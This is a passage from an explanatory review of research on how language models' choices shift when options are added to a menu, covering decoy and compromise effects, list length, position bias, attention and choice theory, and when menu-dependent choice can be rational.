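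*Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024) tested whether adding a decoy candidate makes GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, more likely to choose a target candidate over a competitor. The models acted as recruiters. In a test for a nursing job, the target had 3 years of experience in clinical decision-making and 6 in patient care, the competitor had 6 and 3, and the decoy had 2 and 5. The target therefore beat the decoy on both skills, while the competitor beat it only on clinical decision-making. The prompt described the two skills as equally important. The researchers read GPT-3.5's probabilities directly, sampled GPT-4 100 times per order of the candidates, and averaged over all orders.

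They counted an attraction effect only when the decoy raised the target's probability, which is a stricter test than a shift in the odds between target and competitor. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the softmax formula but adds terms to each option's logit that depend on the rest of the menu. A decoy adds a positive term to its target's logit, and a similar option adds a negative term to the logit of the option it resembles. Suppose the target and competitor both have a logit of 1, and a decoy with a logit of −1 joins them. If the decoy raises the target's logit by 0.1, the odds shift towards the target, but the target's probability falls from 50% to 49% because the decoy takes 6%. If the decoy raises the target's logit by 0.6, the target's probability rises to 62%, which violates regularity.

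By this strict standard, GPT-3.5 showed the attraction effect in all six occupations and GPT-4 in all but mechanical engineer. GPT-4 did show an effect for mechanical engineer when the decoy had the same degree as the target. The average effect was larger in GPT-4.

The researchers also tried every combination of qualifications for the third candidate. Candidates whom only the target dominated helped the target, and those whom only the competitor dominated helped the competitor. Those whom both dominated made little difference. An inferior option therefore shifts the choice by making one of the others look better by comparison, not merely by being inferior. Candidates who were better than the target but could not be hired because they had no work permit also tended to help the target, though less consistently.

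A decoy made GPT-3.5 more likely to choose the target only when the two had the same gender. The prompt indicated gender only through "his" or "her". In two occupations, a male decoy made GPT-3.5 less likely to choose the better-qualified woman. GPT-4 showed no consistent pattern.

A warning in the prompt explained the attraction effect, gave an example and recommended ways to avoid it, but it did not significantly change the average effect in either model. With only six occupations, this comparison could easily miss a moderate improvement. In GPT-4, the warning reduced or even reversed the effect for house cleaners and social psychologists but slightly increased it for other jobs.

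Valkanova and Yordanov point out that the effect gives applicants a reason to submit a second, slightly worse CV under another name. A decoy could also arise by accident if a company's database still contained an applicant's old CV.

The effect also appears outside hiring. *Instructed to Bias* (2023), by Itay Itzhak and colleagues, adapted the 1982 design to choices between products described by price and quality. Valkanova and Yordanov report that it found an attraction effect.

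These findings seem to conflict with those for Jev, where a label similar to the rival took share from it instead of making it more attractive. Rajput and colleagues reject an attraction effect for such labels. But their experiment had no decoy equivalent to a candidate who is worse on every count, because a label such as "Delivery estimate" has no list of attributes on which it could beat another label. The two results could both be right if comparable options compete with each other while clearly worse ones make the option they resemble more attractive. The difference could equally come from the models or the tasks, since no study has tested Jev and the recruiter models with both kinds of option.

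Researchers have had a similar dispute about people. In 2014, two groups reported that they had failed to reproduce the attraction effect in various settings. Huber and his colleagues replied that the effect is reliable when experimenters keep the main features of the original design. The hiring experiment kept those features. It described each candidate by only two qualifications, so the decoy was obviously inferior. The effect may be weaker with real CVs, which contain many qualifications that are hard to compare.

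### Extreme options

The compromise effect, which Itamar Simonson described in 1989, occurs when adding an extreme option makes people more likely to choose the option that is now in the middle. For example, if people are evenly split between a basic and a standard camera, adding a professional model may lead more of them to choose the standard one.

PrefGraph attributes most of GPT-4o-mini's reversals in job screening to this effect. For example, adding "reject" to "hold" and "phone screen" made "hold" the middle option, and the model switched to it. Adding "fast-track" at the other end also tended to move the choice towards the middle.

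A tendency to pick the second item in a list would have the same result as a preference for the middle option. If a prompt lists three actions in order of severity, the middle action is second whether the list starts with the harshest or the mildest, so reversing the list doesn't help. A list such as "hold, reject, phone screen" would separate the two explanations, because its second item is the harshest action.

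PrefGraph describes a different pattern in content moderation, where the actions range from approving a post to suspending the account and involving lawyers. GPT-4o-mini became stricter when a lenient action was added and more moderate when a severe one was added. Suppose the model can hide or remove a post, and "approve" is then added. Hiding is now the middle option, so a compromise effect would favour it, but this pattern would favour removal. The same model may move towards a new extreme in one task and away from it in another. PrefGraph breaks the reversals down by scenario and prompt, not by the kind of option added, so the strength of either tendency is unclear.

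The hiring experiment is better evidence of a compromise effect because it averages over the order of the candidates. When the third candidate had 1 year of experience in one skill and 8 in the other, the candidate with 3 and 6 became the middle one, and GPT-4 tended to choose that candidate more often. The effect was weaker in GPT-3.5. When the added candidate was the most balanced of the three, the target's probability of being chosen fell markedly.

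Models also often choose a compromise when one is added. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) took moral dilemmas with two responses and added two more, a compromise between them and an option that reframed the problem. People and most of the models chose the compromise most often, and some closed models chose it in about half of cases or more. This doesn't violate independence, which allows a chooser to switch to a new option. But adding a compromise can change what a model does even if its odds between the two original responses stay the same.

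### Longer lists

To test the effect of list length, Rajput and colleagues kept the correct label and its rival fixed and padded the list to as many as 255 labels. In one set of lists, they added unrelated labels, such as names of emotions and encyclopedia categories. In the other, they added labels from the same collection and used unrelated ones only when those ran out.

| Labels on the list | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 255 |
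|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds shift, unrelated labels (nats) | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 1.02 |
| Odds shift, same collection (nats) | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy, unrelated labels | 85.2% | 85.3% | 85.2% | 84.7% | 84.0% | 83.0% | 81.4% |
| Accuracy, same collection | 85.5% | 85.6% | 85.6% | 85.5% | 85.9% | 84.9% | 83.9% |

Each time unrelated labels doubled the length of the list, the shift grew by 0.06 to 0.15 nats. A shift of 1 nat lowers a probability of 0.70 to 0.46 or raises it to 0.86. Accuracy hardly changed until the lists became very long, so a company that tracked only accuracy might not notice that its probabilities had changed meaning.

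The direction of the shift also depended on the number of labels. Unrelated labels moved the odds 0.06 nats towards the correct label when the list had four labels, but 0.31 nats away from it when the list had 255. Multiplying the effect of one added option therefore does not give a reliable estimate of the effect of many.

General language models have more trouble choosing from long lists than from short ones. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave open models from the Qwen3, Gemma, Llama and Phi families lists of 5 to 160 options with one correct answer. Accuracy fell on every dataset as the lists grew, and it kept falling in a further test with up to 640 options. Having the models reason first raised accuracy but did not prevent the decline.

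The gap between the model's score for the correct answer and its score for the strongest wrong one also shrank, mainly because the correct answer's score fell while those of the wrong answers stayed fairly stable. This doesn't establish a violation of Luce's condition, because a chooser that satisfies the condition could produce the same pattern. Suppose the correct answer has a strength of 10. On a list of five, the strongest wrong answer has a strength of 2, and the other three total 2. The correct answer then has a probability of 0.71, and the strongest wrong one 0.14. A list of 160 has many more wrong answers, so the strongest may well have a strength of 8, and the rest might total 38. The correct answer's probability is then only 0.18, while the strongest wrong answer's is still 0.14, although no option's strength has changed. Rajput and colleagues avoid this problem by tracking the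 same two labels across lists.

Lin and colleagues' results on position are harder to reconcile with fixed strengths. As lists grew, the models increasingly chose options near the top. When the researchers kept the wrong answers the same and moved the correct one further down, Llama 3.1 8B chose it less often, and the drop was larger in longer lists. A position bias that is minor with three options may therefore dominate with 100. This is also a reason for caution about Jev's stable accuracy, because the correct label and its rival always came first in the main version of that experiment.

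The number of options affects the choice more than the length of the prompt does. Lin and colleagues added up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text without adding options. On average across the amounts they tried, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose by about one percentage point on general questions that require combining facts and fell by 6.5 points on medical cases. Rajput and colleagues added up to 128 unrelated yes/no questions to the same call to Jev, and the probability of the correct label changed by less than 0.001 on average. Jev was therefore sensitive only to the options of the question it was answering.

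### Shopping agents and simulated consumers

Sellers would gain most from decoys in online shopping, but experiments on shopping agents have concentrated on how products are presented. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) varied prices, ratings, the order of the products and short persuasive messages. Some messages changed the probability of choosing a product by more than 50 percentage points, and some agents relied almost entirely on a product's position. When people faced the same choices, the messages shifted their choices by only about 10 points, and the order by a statistically insignificant 4.

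Allouah and colleagues also never varied which products were on offer. The study of Apple Watch choices did, but it measures distance from random utility with a single number, which doesn't separate the effect of adding a decoy from the effect of adding any other watch.

An agent this sensitive to presentation would complicate a test of decoys, because an extra listing also moves other products down the page. Choice rates can also hide the size of an effect. Buecheler and colleagues found six kinds of sales claim that each won a product at least 95% of choices when prices were equal, but the price increase needed to cancel the claim's effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Similarly, a decoy could do little to raise the share of a product that was already chosen 95% of the time, even if it strongly affected the agent. Comparing the prices at which the agent chose the target half the time, with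 and without the decoy, would reveal the effect.

Some economic theory assumes that the other options on a menu don't distort an AI agent's choice. In *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) model human shoppers who give too much weight to whichever of price and quality stands out on the menu. They cite the American retailer Williams-Sonoma, whose existing bread maker sold better after it introduced a larger, more expensive one. In their model, an AI assistant that recommends two products can leave a shopper worse off. A shopper who would have chosen a premium product over a basic one may choose a mid-range product if the assistant shows it in place of the basic one, even though the premium product is the better buy and has become cheaper. An agent that makes the choice itself avoids this mistake, because the model assumes that it always finds the product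 with the highest true value to the customer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 show the attraction effect, which is a reason to test that assumption.

Market researchers also use language models as stand-ins for human consumers. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) compared people with their digital twins, language models each given one person's answers to more than 500 questions. One of the project's 19 studies covered attraction and compromise effects. Across all 19, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged only 0.20. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random answers score 0.629, the twins scored 0.748, only slightly above the 0.734 of the same model with no personal information. A twin's reaction to a decoy would therefore be weak evidence of how that person would react.

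Researchers could also draw the wrong conclusions about people in general from twins. In a study of entertaining news headlines, accuracy reminders made the twins favour true headlines over false ones more strongly when deciding what to share, as earlier published research would predict, but had no significant effect on the people. The attraction effect is a textbook finding, so a twin that showed it might be reproducing the literature instead of simulating a shopper. Peng and colleagues also list "hyper-rationality" among the twins' typical distortions, and this distortion could hide an effect that real shoppers show.

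## Why a model's odds depend on the whole list

Adding an unrelated label changed Jev's odds between two other labels even though the new label took only 0.1% of the probability, so something other than that lost probability must have caused the change. The four main possible explanations are that the model compares the options as it reads them, mixes up their positions or letters, spreads its attention too thinly over a long list, or switches between several rankings. More than one of these can happen at once, and most of the evidence for them comes from models' answers rather than their internal workings.

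### Reading the options together

A language model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises the vectors layer by layer. One step in each layer, called attention, adds to a token's vector a weighted average of information from other tokens in the prompt. After a few layers, the vector for "phone screen" can therefore also contain information about "hold".

In most models that generate text, each token's vector can depend only on that token and the ones before it. An added option can therefore affect the choice in two ways. It can change the vectors of the options listed after it, and it can change the vector of the prompt's last token, from which the model computes the logits for its answer. An option at the top of the list can do both, but one at the bottom can do only the second. Jev's results are consistent with this explanation. A label similar to the rival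 moved the average odds by 0.18 nats when it was at the top of the list and by 0.10 nats when it was at the bottom. But the researchers could observe only Jev's outputs, and position bias could produce a similar difference.

Better evidence comes from the two other systems that Rajput and colleagues ran on the same texts. Kev-4B scores each label separately, so it cannot compare them, while Qwen3.5-4B-Base had the whole list in its prompt.

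| | Kev-4B | Jev | Qwen3.5-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds shift from one added label (nats) | 0.01–0.03 | 0.20–0.52 | 0.70–1.10 |
| Change in log-odds of the correct label against the rival and its paraphrase combined | −0.56 | −0.11 | −0.43 |
| Accuracy, two labels | 74.7% | 72.9% | 54.9% |
| Accuracy, 255 labels, unrelated padding | 57.8% | 62.7% | 49.7% |
| Accuracy, 255 labels, padding from the same collection | 59.2% | 67.8% | 51.0% |

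The accuracy figures cover only contested texts, which are harder than average. Kev-4B behaves almost as Luce's formula predicts. Its odds between two labels hardly change when the rest of the list does. Adding a paraphrase of the rival label lowers the correct label's log-odds against the rival and paraphrase combined by 0.56 nats, close to the 0.69 the formula predicts.

Qwen's large shifts are harder to interpret. With two labels, it was right 54.9% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from random guessing. It is also a base model, not trained to follow instructions. A model that is good at classification might shift much less with the same list. The comparison supports the view that a list in the prompt makes odds unstable, but 0.70–1.10 nats is a poor guide to how unstable they are in a capable chat model.

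Kev-4B, which scores each label separately, started with the highest accuracy but lost 16.9 percentage points when unrelated labels were added to bring the list to 255, while Jev lost 10.2. Each extra label gives a separate scorer another chance to rate a wrong answer highest. A system that compares labels might recognise that a new one doesn't belong, but the same comparison could change the odds between the others. This explanation is a guess, because the systems also differ in their training.

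Jev's sensitivity to context does not extend beyond the question being answered. Its probabilities did not measurably change when researchers added unrelated questions to the same call, a question about one of the two labels, or a name for the original question that suggested which label was right. In all nine conditions, the average probability of the correct label changed by less than 0.0006. When the researchers turned each label into its own yes/no question, adding more labels moved the ratio between the "yes" probabilities by no more than 0.02 nats. Jev therefore scores labels nearly independently when they are not options in the same question.

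Rajput and colleagues infer that the system encodes a question's options jointly, which fits these results, but they did not test the mechanism. Jev may also process each question separately. If so, the other questions could not have affected the odds, and we can learn little from their lack of effect about a chat model that reads everything in one prompt. With an open model, an experimenter could test for joint encoding by blocking attention between the options and checking whether the odds stop changing.

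### Places and letters

When the answer is a letter, the model has to judge the options and also match its judgment to the right letter. Occasional matching errors can change the odds even if the judgments stay the same. Suppose a model favours "phone screen" with probability 0.7 and "hold" with probability 0.3, but one time in ten it gives the next letter instead of the right one, with A following the last letter. With two options, every error produces the other letter, so the probabilities become 0.66 and 0.34.

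Adding "reject", which the model never favours, to the end of the list "hold, phone screen" redirects slips from "phone screen" to "reject", while slips from "hold" still go to "phone screen". The probabities become 0.66 for "phone screen", 0.27 for "hold" and 0.07 for "reject", and the log-odds of "phone screen" over "hold" rise by 0.23 nats. If the list instead starts with "phone screen" and then "hold", the log-odds fall by 0.05 nats. Averaging over all six orders leaves a rise of 0.09 nats, so balancing the order removes most of this effect but not all.

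Buchanan and Foster suggest that sensitivity to position makes models treat identical portfolios differently and also makes their odds between two portfolios more likely to shift when a third is added. They report that measures of the two effects "covary strongly", citing Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3 14B, which do badly on both. But across all twelve models, the correlation calculated from their published scores is only 0.24, which chance could easily produce with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite put nearly all its probability on one label when the portfolios were identical, yet had one of the best independence scores, at 0.80. Gemma 2 9B split its probability fairly evenly but scored only 0.33 on independence.

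Their correction for order also weakens the position account. They apply it to the odds before calculating the independence index, so a constant bonus for being listed first cancels out. The bonus does vary from menu to menu. Qwen 3 8B favoured the first portfolio by 0.30 nats on menus chosen for statistical efficiency but the second by 0.97 nats on a random sample. But a bonus remains after the correction only if it depends on which portfolio is in which place, as in the example of the slips.

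The fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B provide a sharper test. All three copies trained towards the same attitude to risk showed almost no position bias between two identical portfolios, with an average gap of roughly 0.01 nats between the two labels. Their independence scores still fell as low as 0.50, so large menu effects remained.

*Rigel-Ladon* (2026) studied Laya, a small model that reads a text, a question and all the options in one pass and returns a probability for each option. Laya and a second model also violated independence on lists of 2 to 35 options. But moving the correct option to different places in the list changed accuracy by more than chance would explain in only one of six comparisons.

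The wording of the labels doesn't explain Jev's shifts either. On 200 texts, Rajput and colleagues replaced the labels with neutral names such as "Option 37" and moved the original wording into a description. Adding a label similar to the rival then produced a typical shift of 0.32 nats, compared with 0.29 under the original names. An option's position and letter affect many models' choices, but they don't seem to be the main reason the odds depend on the whole list.

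### Attention on long lists

Attention uses softmax too. It gives every item a score and turns the scores into weights that add up to one, so each new item takes some weight from the others. If one item's score is higher than every other's by a fixed amount, its weight falls as the list grows:

| Items | Weight of the top item, lead of 4 | Weight of the top item, lead of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96% | Over 99.9% |
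| 16 | 78% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 36% | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 69% |

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that this spreading is unavoidable when the scores have fixed limits. If every score lies between m and M, the top item's exponential is at most exp(M), and the sum over n items is at least n × exp(m). So no item's weight can exceed exp(M − m) / n, which approaches zero as n grows. The paper also shows that attention scores have such limits in transformers with a finite vocabulary when attention covers the whole input.

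The paper illustrates the result with a small network trained to report the class of the highest-priority item in sets of up to 16 items. As the sets grew beyond that size, the network's attention weights gradually became nearly equal. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026), a later paper on the same task, reports that the published softmax network was right on only 22.6% of sets with 4,096 items, and that the best published remedy reached 62.7%. A new layer that compares priorities directly and runs at a temperature of zero was right on at least 99.95% of sets with up to 16,384 items, so the failure comes from softmax rather than from the number of items alone.

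The proof has little bearing on short lists, because with a lead of 10, the top item keeps nearly all the weight even among 100 options. *Beyond Multiplicity Correction* (2026) analyses attention when the number of distractors grows exponentially with the length of the vectors, and derives thresholds that separate success from failure. Both the number of items and how sharply the model scores them matter.

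Spreading attention over more options also doesn't directly change the odds between two of them, because softmax keeps the ratio of their attention weights fixed, but it could change the odds indirectly. Suppose the gap of 0.85 nats between "phone screen" and "hold" depends on how much information the model's last step gathers about those two options. If their combined attention weight fell by half, the gap might fall to about 0.43 nats, lowering the odds from 2.3 to 1.5. Long lists would then pull every pair of options towards even odds, or towards whatever bias the model has when it lacks information.

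Some of the evidence fits the idea that attention spreads out as lists grow. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, the correct answer's score fell fastest as options were added, and unrelated labels moved Jev's odds against the correct label. But added options helped the correct answer against its rival for Laya and the other model tested with it, and Jev's odds also moved slightly in that direction with four labels. Length alone can't be responsible, because thousands of tokens of irrelevant text did less damage in Lin's experiment than extra options did. To test the idea on Jev, researchers could plot each text's odds shift against its starting odds. If attention is spreading out, the odds should shift away from whichever label the text favoured at first, whether that was the correct label or its rival.

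Longer lists don't always lower accuracy. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) compared questions with 5 and 11 options. The difference in accuracy was significant for every model on bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles, but not for GPT-4o or the Llama models on grade-school maths problems. This is possibly because a model can often solve a maths problem first and then look for its answer on the list, so the other options matter less.

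### Several rankings in one model

A model could also violate Luce's condition without comparing the options at all. Suppose it follows one ranking half the time and the opposite ranking the other half:

| Ranking, best to worst | Share of calls | Pick from a and b | Pick from a, b and c |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, a, b | Half | a | c |
| b, a, c | Half | b | b |

The odds of a to b are 1:1 when only those two are available and 0:1 when c is added. Both rankings are consistent and neither has changed, but a loses all its picks because the ranking that places a above b places c above a.

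*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* fits a model of this kind to the pairwise choices of seven open language models. They compared 50 items in each of four categories: jokes, people in driverless-car dilemmas, American cities by population, and isotopes by half-life. In the fitted model, each choice starts by drawing ranking k with probability πₖ. With probability αₖ the pick is then a coin toss, and otherwise it follows a Bradley–Terry model with that ranking's scores, θ:

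P(i beats j) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ / 2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + exp(θⱼₖ − θᵢₖ))]

To check that the extra rankings weren't just fitting noise, the researchers fitted the model to four fifths of the pairs and predicted the rest. In most cases, allowing up to five rankings predicted these pairs at least as well as using a single ranking, with the largest gains on the dilemmas and half-lives. Intransitivity also remained when they looked at one prompt wording and one presentation order at a time, so pooling different prompts doesn't fully explain it.

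DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices between cities are an example. Two of its inferred rankings, with a combined weight of 41%, put Denver third of the 50 cities by population and almost level with New York. Its most heavily weighted ranking put Denver 41st. If the model had to choose between Denver and a city that all its rankings place around 20th, Denver would win under the first two rankings and lose under the most heavily weighted one. Adding New York to the options would take nearly all of the other city's picks under the most heavily weighted ranking, but only about half of Denver's under the first two, so the odds between the original two cities would move sharply towards Denver.

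No one has run that test. The study's data contain only pairs, so extending its rankings to larger menus is an inference. The study claims only that models behave as if they had several rankings, not that these exist as separate mechanisms inside them. Errors that rise and fall together for similar items could produce some of the same patterns. The estimated number of rankings is also uncertain when it is large. On the dilemmas, DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices imply the equivalent of 4.9 equally weighted rankings, close to the maximum of five that the researchers allowed. In simulations, their method was less reliable with five rankings than with four or fewer.

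Mixed rankings cannot explain every menu effect. A fixed mixture of rankings is a random utility model, so adding an option can't raise the probability of one already on the menu. In the example, b keeps its probability of one half and a falls to zero. But Jev's response to unrelated labels violates this rule, as do the hiring decisions in which a decoy made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more likely to choose the target. A mixture could account for those results only if the menu changed how often each ranking applied, which would still require some process that takes the menu into account.

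One ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices on three of the four tasks, all except jokes, yet the model had the lowest independence score in the portfolio experiment. The tasks are too different for this to be conclusive, but a model can evidently have very unstable odds on one task even when a single ranking describes its choices on most others.

### Scale and step-by-step reasoning

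In the portfolio experiment, the larger versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and GPT-4o all scored worse on independence than the smaller ones, the opposite of what we would expect if menu effects came from limited ability. Much of the difference reflects the larger models' stronger preferences. Measured in points of return, the larger model's shift was smaller for Llama, nearly the same for Qwen and greater only for GPT-4o.

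Other tasks show no clearer trend. In the hiring experiment, the attraction effect was larger in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5. But when Tripathi and colleagues had Llama 3 models judge answers, the 70-billion-parameter model reversed the order of two answers less often than the 8-billion-parameter model.

In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) tested whether context outside the list of options affects the choices of 12 models. Each model chose between a standard and a premium version of a product after reading a cue, such as that the purchase was a treat or a routine replacement. On average, models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version after a cue that suggested pleasure as after one that suggested practicality. The cues had less effect on the two largest of four Qwen 3 models than on the two smaller ones, but about three times as much effect on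 Gemma 3 27B as on Gemma 3 4B. Letting the Qwen models reason first didn't reduce the effect, and it significantly increased it in two of them. Every menu had two products, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding a third option would change a model's choice.

Reasoning also made position bias worse in the small models that Buchanan and Foster asked to explain themselves before choosing a portfolio:

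| Model | Bonus for the first option, no reasoning (nats) | With reasoning (nats) | In points of return, no reasoning | In points of return, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 2.63 | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 1.52 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 2.13 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.30 | −1.14 | 1.0 | −1.9 |

The last two columns show the bonus divided by kappa, which measures how strongly the model responds to the portfolios. Reasoning also strengthened those responses, but the bias grew faster in all four models, and in Qwen 3 8B the bias switched to favor the second option.

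That seems to contradict Li, Li and colleagues, who found almost no position bias in models that reason at length. But they tested knowledge questions, where reasoning can lead to the correct answer whatever the order. A choice between two reasonable portfolios has no correct answer, and a small model may write a justification for the one it noticed first.

None of these experiments directly tests whether reasoning restores independence, which would require adding or removing an option both with reasoning on and with it off. The closest evidence comes from Lin and colleagues, who gave Llama 3.1 8B lists of increasing length and tried having it reason step by step, criticise its own answer, use worked examples or compare the options in pairs. Some of these strategies raised its accuracy, but with all of them, including pairwise comparison, accuracy still fell substantially as the list grew.

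## When a choice should depend on the menu

GPT-4o-mini's switch from "phone screen" to "hold" when "reject" joined the list violates contraction consistency, but a violation is not automatically an error. To show that such a switch is an error, we need four premises:

1. The chooser does not pick the added option.
2. The added option gives the chooser no new information about the others.
3. The other options lead to the same outcomes as before.
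4. A rational chooser who prefers one outcome to another keeps that preference as long as its information stays the same.

If all four are true, at least one of the two choices went against the chooser's own preference.

Whether the added option gets chosen matters, especially when a study measures odds. In the pet example, the odds of "dog" over "cat" doubled only because half of the cat lovers picked "feline", which wasn't a mistake. That reason can't justify a shift in Jev's odds when the added label is unrelated and takes almost none of the probability.

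The premise about stable preferences covers only strict preferences. A recruiter who thinks "hold" and "phone screen" are equally good can pick one today and the other tomorrow without being inconsistent. Since reversals are most common between options that a model rates almost equally, some reversals may be harmless.

### What an added option can reveal

The best-known objection comes from Luce and Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957), and *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) retells it. A diner whose menu lists only steak and fish orders fish. When the waiter says the restaurant also has snails and frogs' legs, the diner switches to steak. The diner trusts only a good restaurant to cook steak well, and knows from experience that only good restaurants serve frogs' legs.

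An example with invented numbers shows why this is rational. Suppose fish is worth 6 to the diner anywhere, while steak is worth 10 in a good restaurant and 2 in a bad one. Before seeing the menu, the diner thinks the restaurant has a 40% chance of being good. If 30% of good restaurants and 5% of bad ones serve frogs' legs, a menu without them lowers that chance to 33%, so steak is worth 4.6 on average and fish is the better order. A menu with frogs' legs raises the chance to 80% and the average value of steak to 8.4, so steak is the better order.

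Information can also make an option less attractive. Sen's example is a person who accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays home if the acquaintance also offers cocaine.

In these cases, the clue is that someone made the offer. The wording of an option can also be a clue, as in an example from the forum thread *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?* One bet pays £10 if 1 + 1 = 2. Another pays £30 if the smallest prime factor of 1,019,489 ends in 1. The chance of that seems to be slightly under 25%, so the £10 bet looks better. Then a third bet appears, which pays £20 if 1,019,489 = 71 × 83 × 173. Anyone who checks the multiplication learns that the smallest prime factor is 71, so the £30 bet is certain to win.

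A language model could reasonably draw either kind of inference. An employer who offers only "hold" and "phone screen" seems to have ruled out rejection, which suggests the applicant has already passed a first check. Adding "reject" removes that hint, which might make "hold" the more sensible choice. PrefGraph generated the menus mechanically, but nothing in the model's input showed that.

This justification is weaker, however, because the system prompt gave GPT-4o-mini an explicit if-then rule for each action, which left less to infer from the list. The same type of prompt accounted for 6 of the 15 reversals in job screening.

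Adding a dominated portfolio gives a model even less reason to change its choice, because the prompt already states each portfolio's return and risk. Adding an unrelated label also has no obvious bearing on which of two banking labels fits a customer's message.

### When the menu changes the outcome

An option can also change the outcome of choosing another one without revealing anything. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, quote Sen's example of a guest at dinner who politely takes nothing when one apple is left in the basket, but takes an apple when there are two. The second apple changes the guest's choice between taking the first apple and taking nothing, although the guest has learned nothing about how the first apple tastes.

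Bhattacharyya and colleagues separate this case from the diner's because one can't describe what the guest cares about without mentioning the menu. Whether an apple is the last one depends on what else is in the basket. The diner cares about the quality of the steak, which doesn't depend on the menu, although the menu provides evidence about it.

Fairness can also make a choice depend on the menu. In another example from Luce and Raiffa, an arbitrator compares how far each of two parties falls short of the best result available to it. If some outcomes become unavailable, the original settlement may now give one party its best possible result while the other still falls short. The arbitrator may then reasonably choose a different settlement, even though the original one is still available.

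Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded that we can judge whether choices are consistent only by referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

### Redescribing the options

One reply is that taking the last apple is a different outcome from taking one of two apples. A guest who ranks taking one of two apples first, taking nothing second and taking the last apple third follows the same ordinary ranking both times.

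But if we can redescribe options without limit, we can excuse any choice. We could describe GPT-4o-mini's options as "phone screen, from a list of two" and "phone screen, from a list of three". No option would then appear on more than one menu, so even a model that picked at random would satisfy contraction consistency.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues make this precise by grouping the menus in which choosing x means the same thing to the chooser. Each new option is then x paired with one of these groups. If all the menus containing x form a single group, the ordinary test of independence applies. If every menu is its own group, no set of choices can violate independence. A useful grouping lies in between and distinguishes menus only by a feature the chooser cares about, such as whether an apple is the last one.

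Rajput and colleagues conclude that Jev's probabilities are meaningful only relative to the list of options that produced them. This is good advice for users, but it does not justify the shifts, because it would apply to any shift.

Bossert and Suzumura propose a stricter approach. They leave the options as they are and write the norm as a list of forbidden choices, each pairing a menu with an option the chooser may not take from it. The chooser must then follow the same preference relation among the permitted options on every menu. For example, suppose a guest takes a pear from a tray of two pears. If someone adds an apple, which the norm forbids the guest to take, the permitted choices are still a pear or nothing, so the guest must take a pear again.

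This approach assumes that the chooser always obeys the norm. Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that someone who loves mangoes and has not eaten one for five years may take the last mango anyway. The assumption is easier to check for a language model if the norm is in the system prompt, because the experimenter knows the norm and can remove it. Norms that a model learned in training are harder to identify.

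A violation is therefore evidence that either the experimenter has not described the options as the chooser sees them or the chooser is inconsistent. Bhattacharyya and colleagues add that an observer can never be certain which is true, because the chooser might always have some further concern that the description leaves out. But explaining a violation by such a concern is useful only if the explanation predicts which choices should change with the menu and which should not.

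### Shorter answer scales

The answers on a survey scale partly get their meaning from each other. In the survey example in *Measuring the Machine*, removing "not at all important" from the question about family lowered the share of "very important" answers from 84% to 75% and raised the share of "not very important" answers from 7% to 15%. "Not very important" might reasonably have meant something different once it was the most negative answer available.

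But a change in meaning should probably have moved the answers the other way. Suppose a respondent rates the importance of family from 0 to 100 and treats the answers as equal parts of that range:

| Answer | Range with four answers | Range with three answers |
|---|---|---|
| Very important | 75–100 | 67–100 |
| Rather important | 50–75 | 33–67 |
| Not very important | 25–50 | 0–33 |
| Not at all important | 0–25 | |

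If shortening the list changed what the answers meant, everyone who chose "very important" from the longer list would still choose it, and some who chose "rather important" would switch to it. "Not very important" could gain only the few respondents who had chosen the missing answer. A change in meaning therefore doesn't explain why "very important" lost nine percentage points. Fixed meanings don't explain the drop either, because it violates regularity.

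The models may have responded more to the wording of the answers than to their meaning. Even without a substantive question, they strongly favoured "very important", and they gave low probability to answers containing "rather" whatever the question. On a question about religion, correcting for these baseline preferences roughly halved the probability that PaLM, a Google model, gave to "very important".

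The method also suggests that the models' prompts included the list of answers. The study scored each answer separately and then scaled the scores to add up to 100%. If each score had depended only on the question and that one answer, removing "not at all important" would have left the ratio of the other two unchanged.

The shift therefore looks like an error, but the evidence is limited. *Measuring the Machine* gives the percentages as what a model "might" do, without saying how often such shifts occurred. It used Google models from 2022 that are no longer available. People may not divide a scale into equal parts, so comparing the models with people who answered the same shortened question would help show whether the shift is an error.

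Rewriting survey answers as complete statements could test whether choices shift because removing an answer changes what the others mean. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (2024) turns survey answers into statements such as "I feel very secure these days", partly because bare multiple-choice answers may lose some of their meaning. The meaning of "Family is very important in my life" depends less on the other options than the meaning of "very important" does. If removing an option still caused the same shift between complete statements, a change in meaning would be a less likely explanation.

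### Refusing every option

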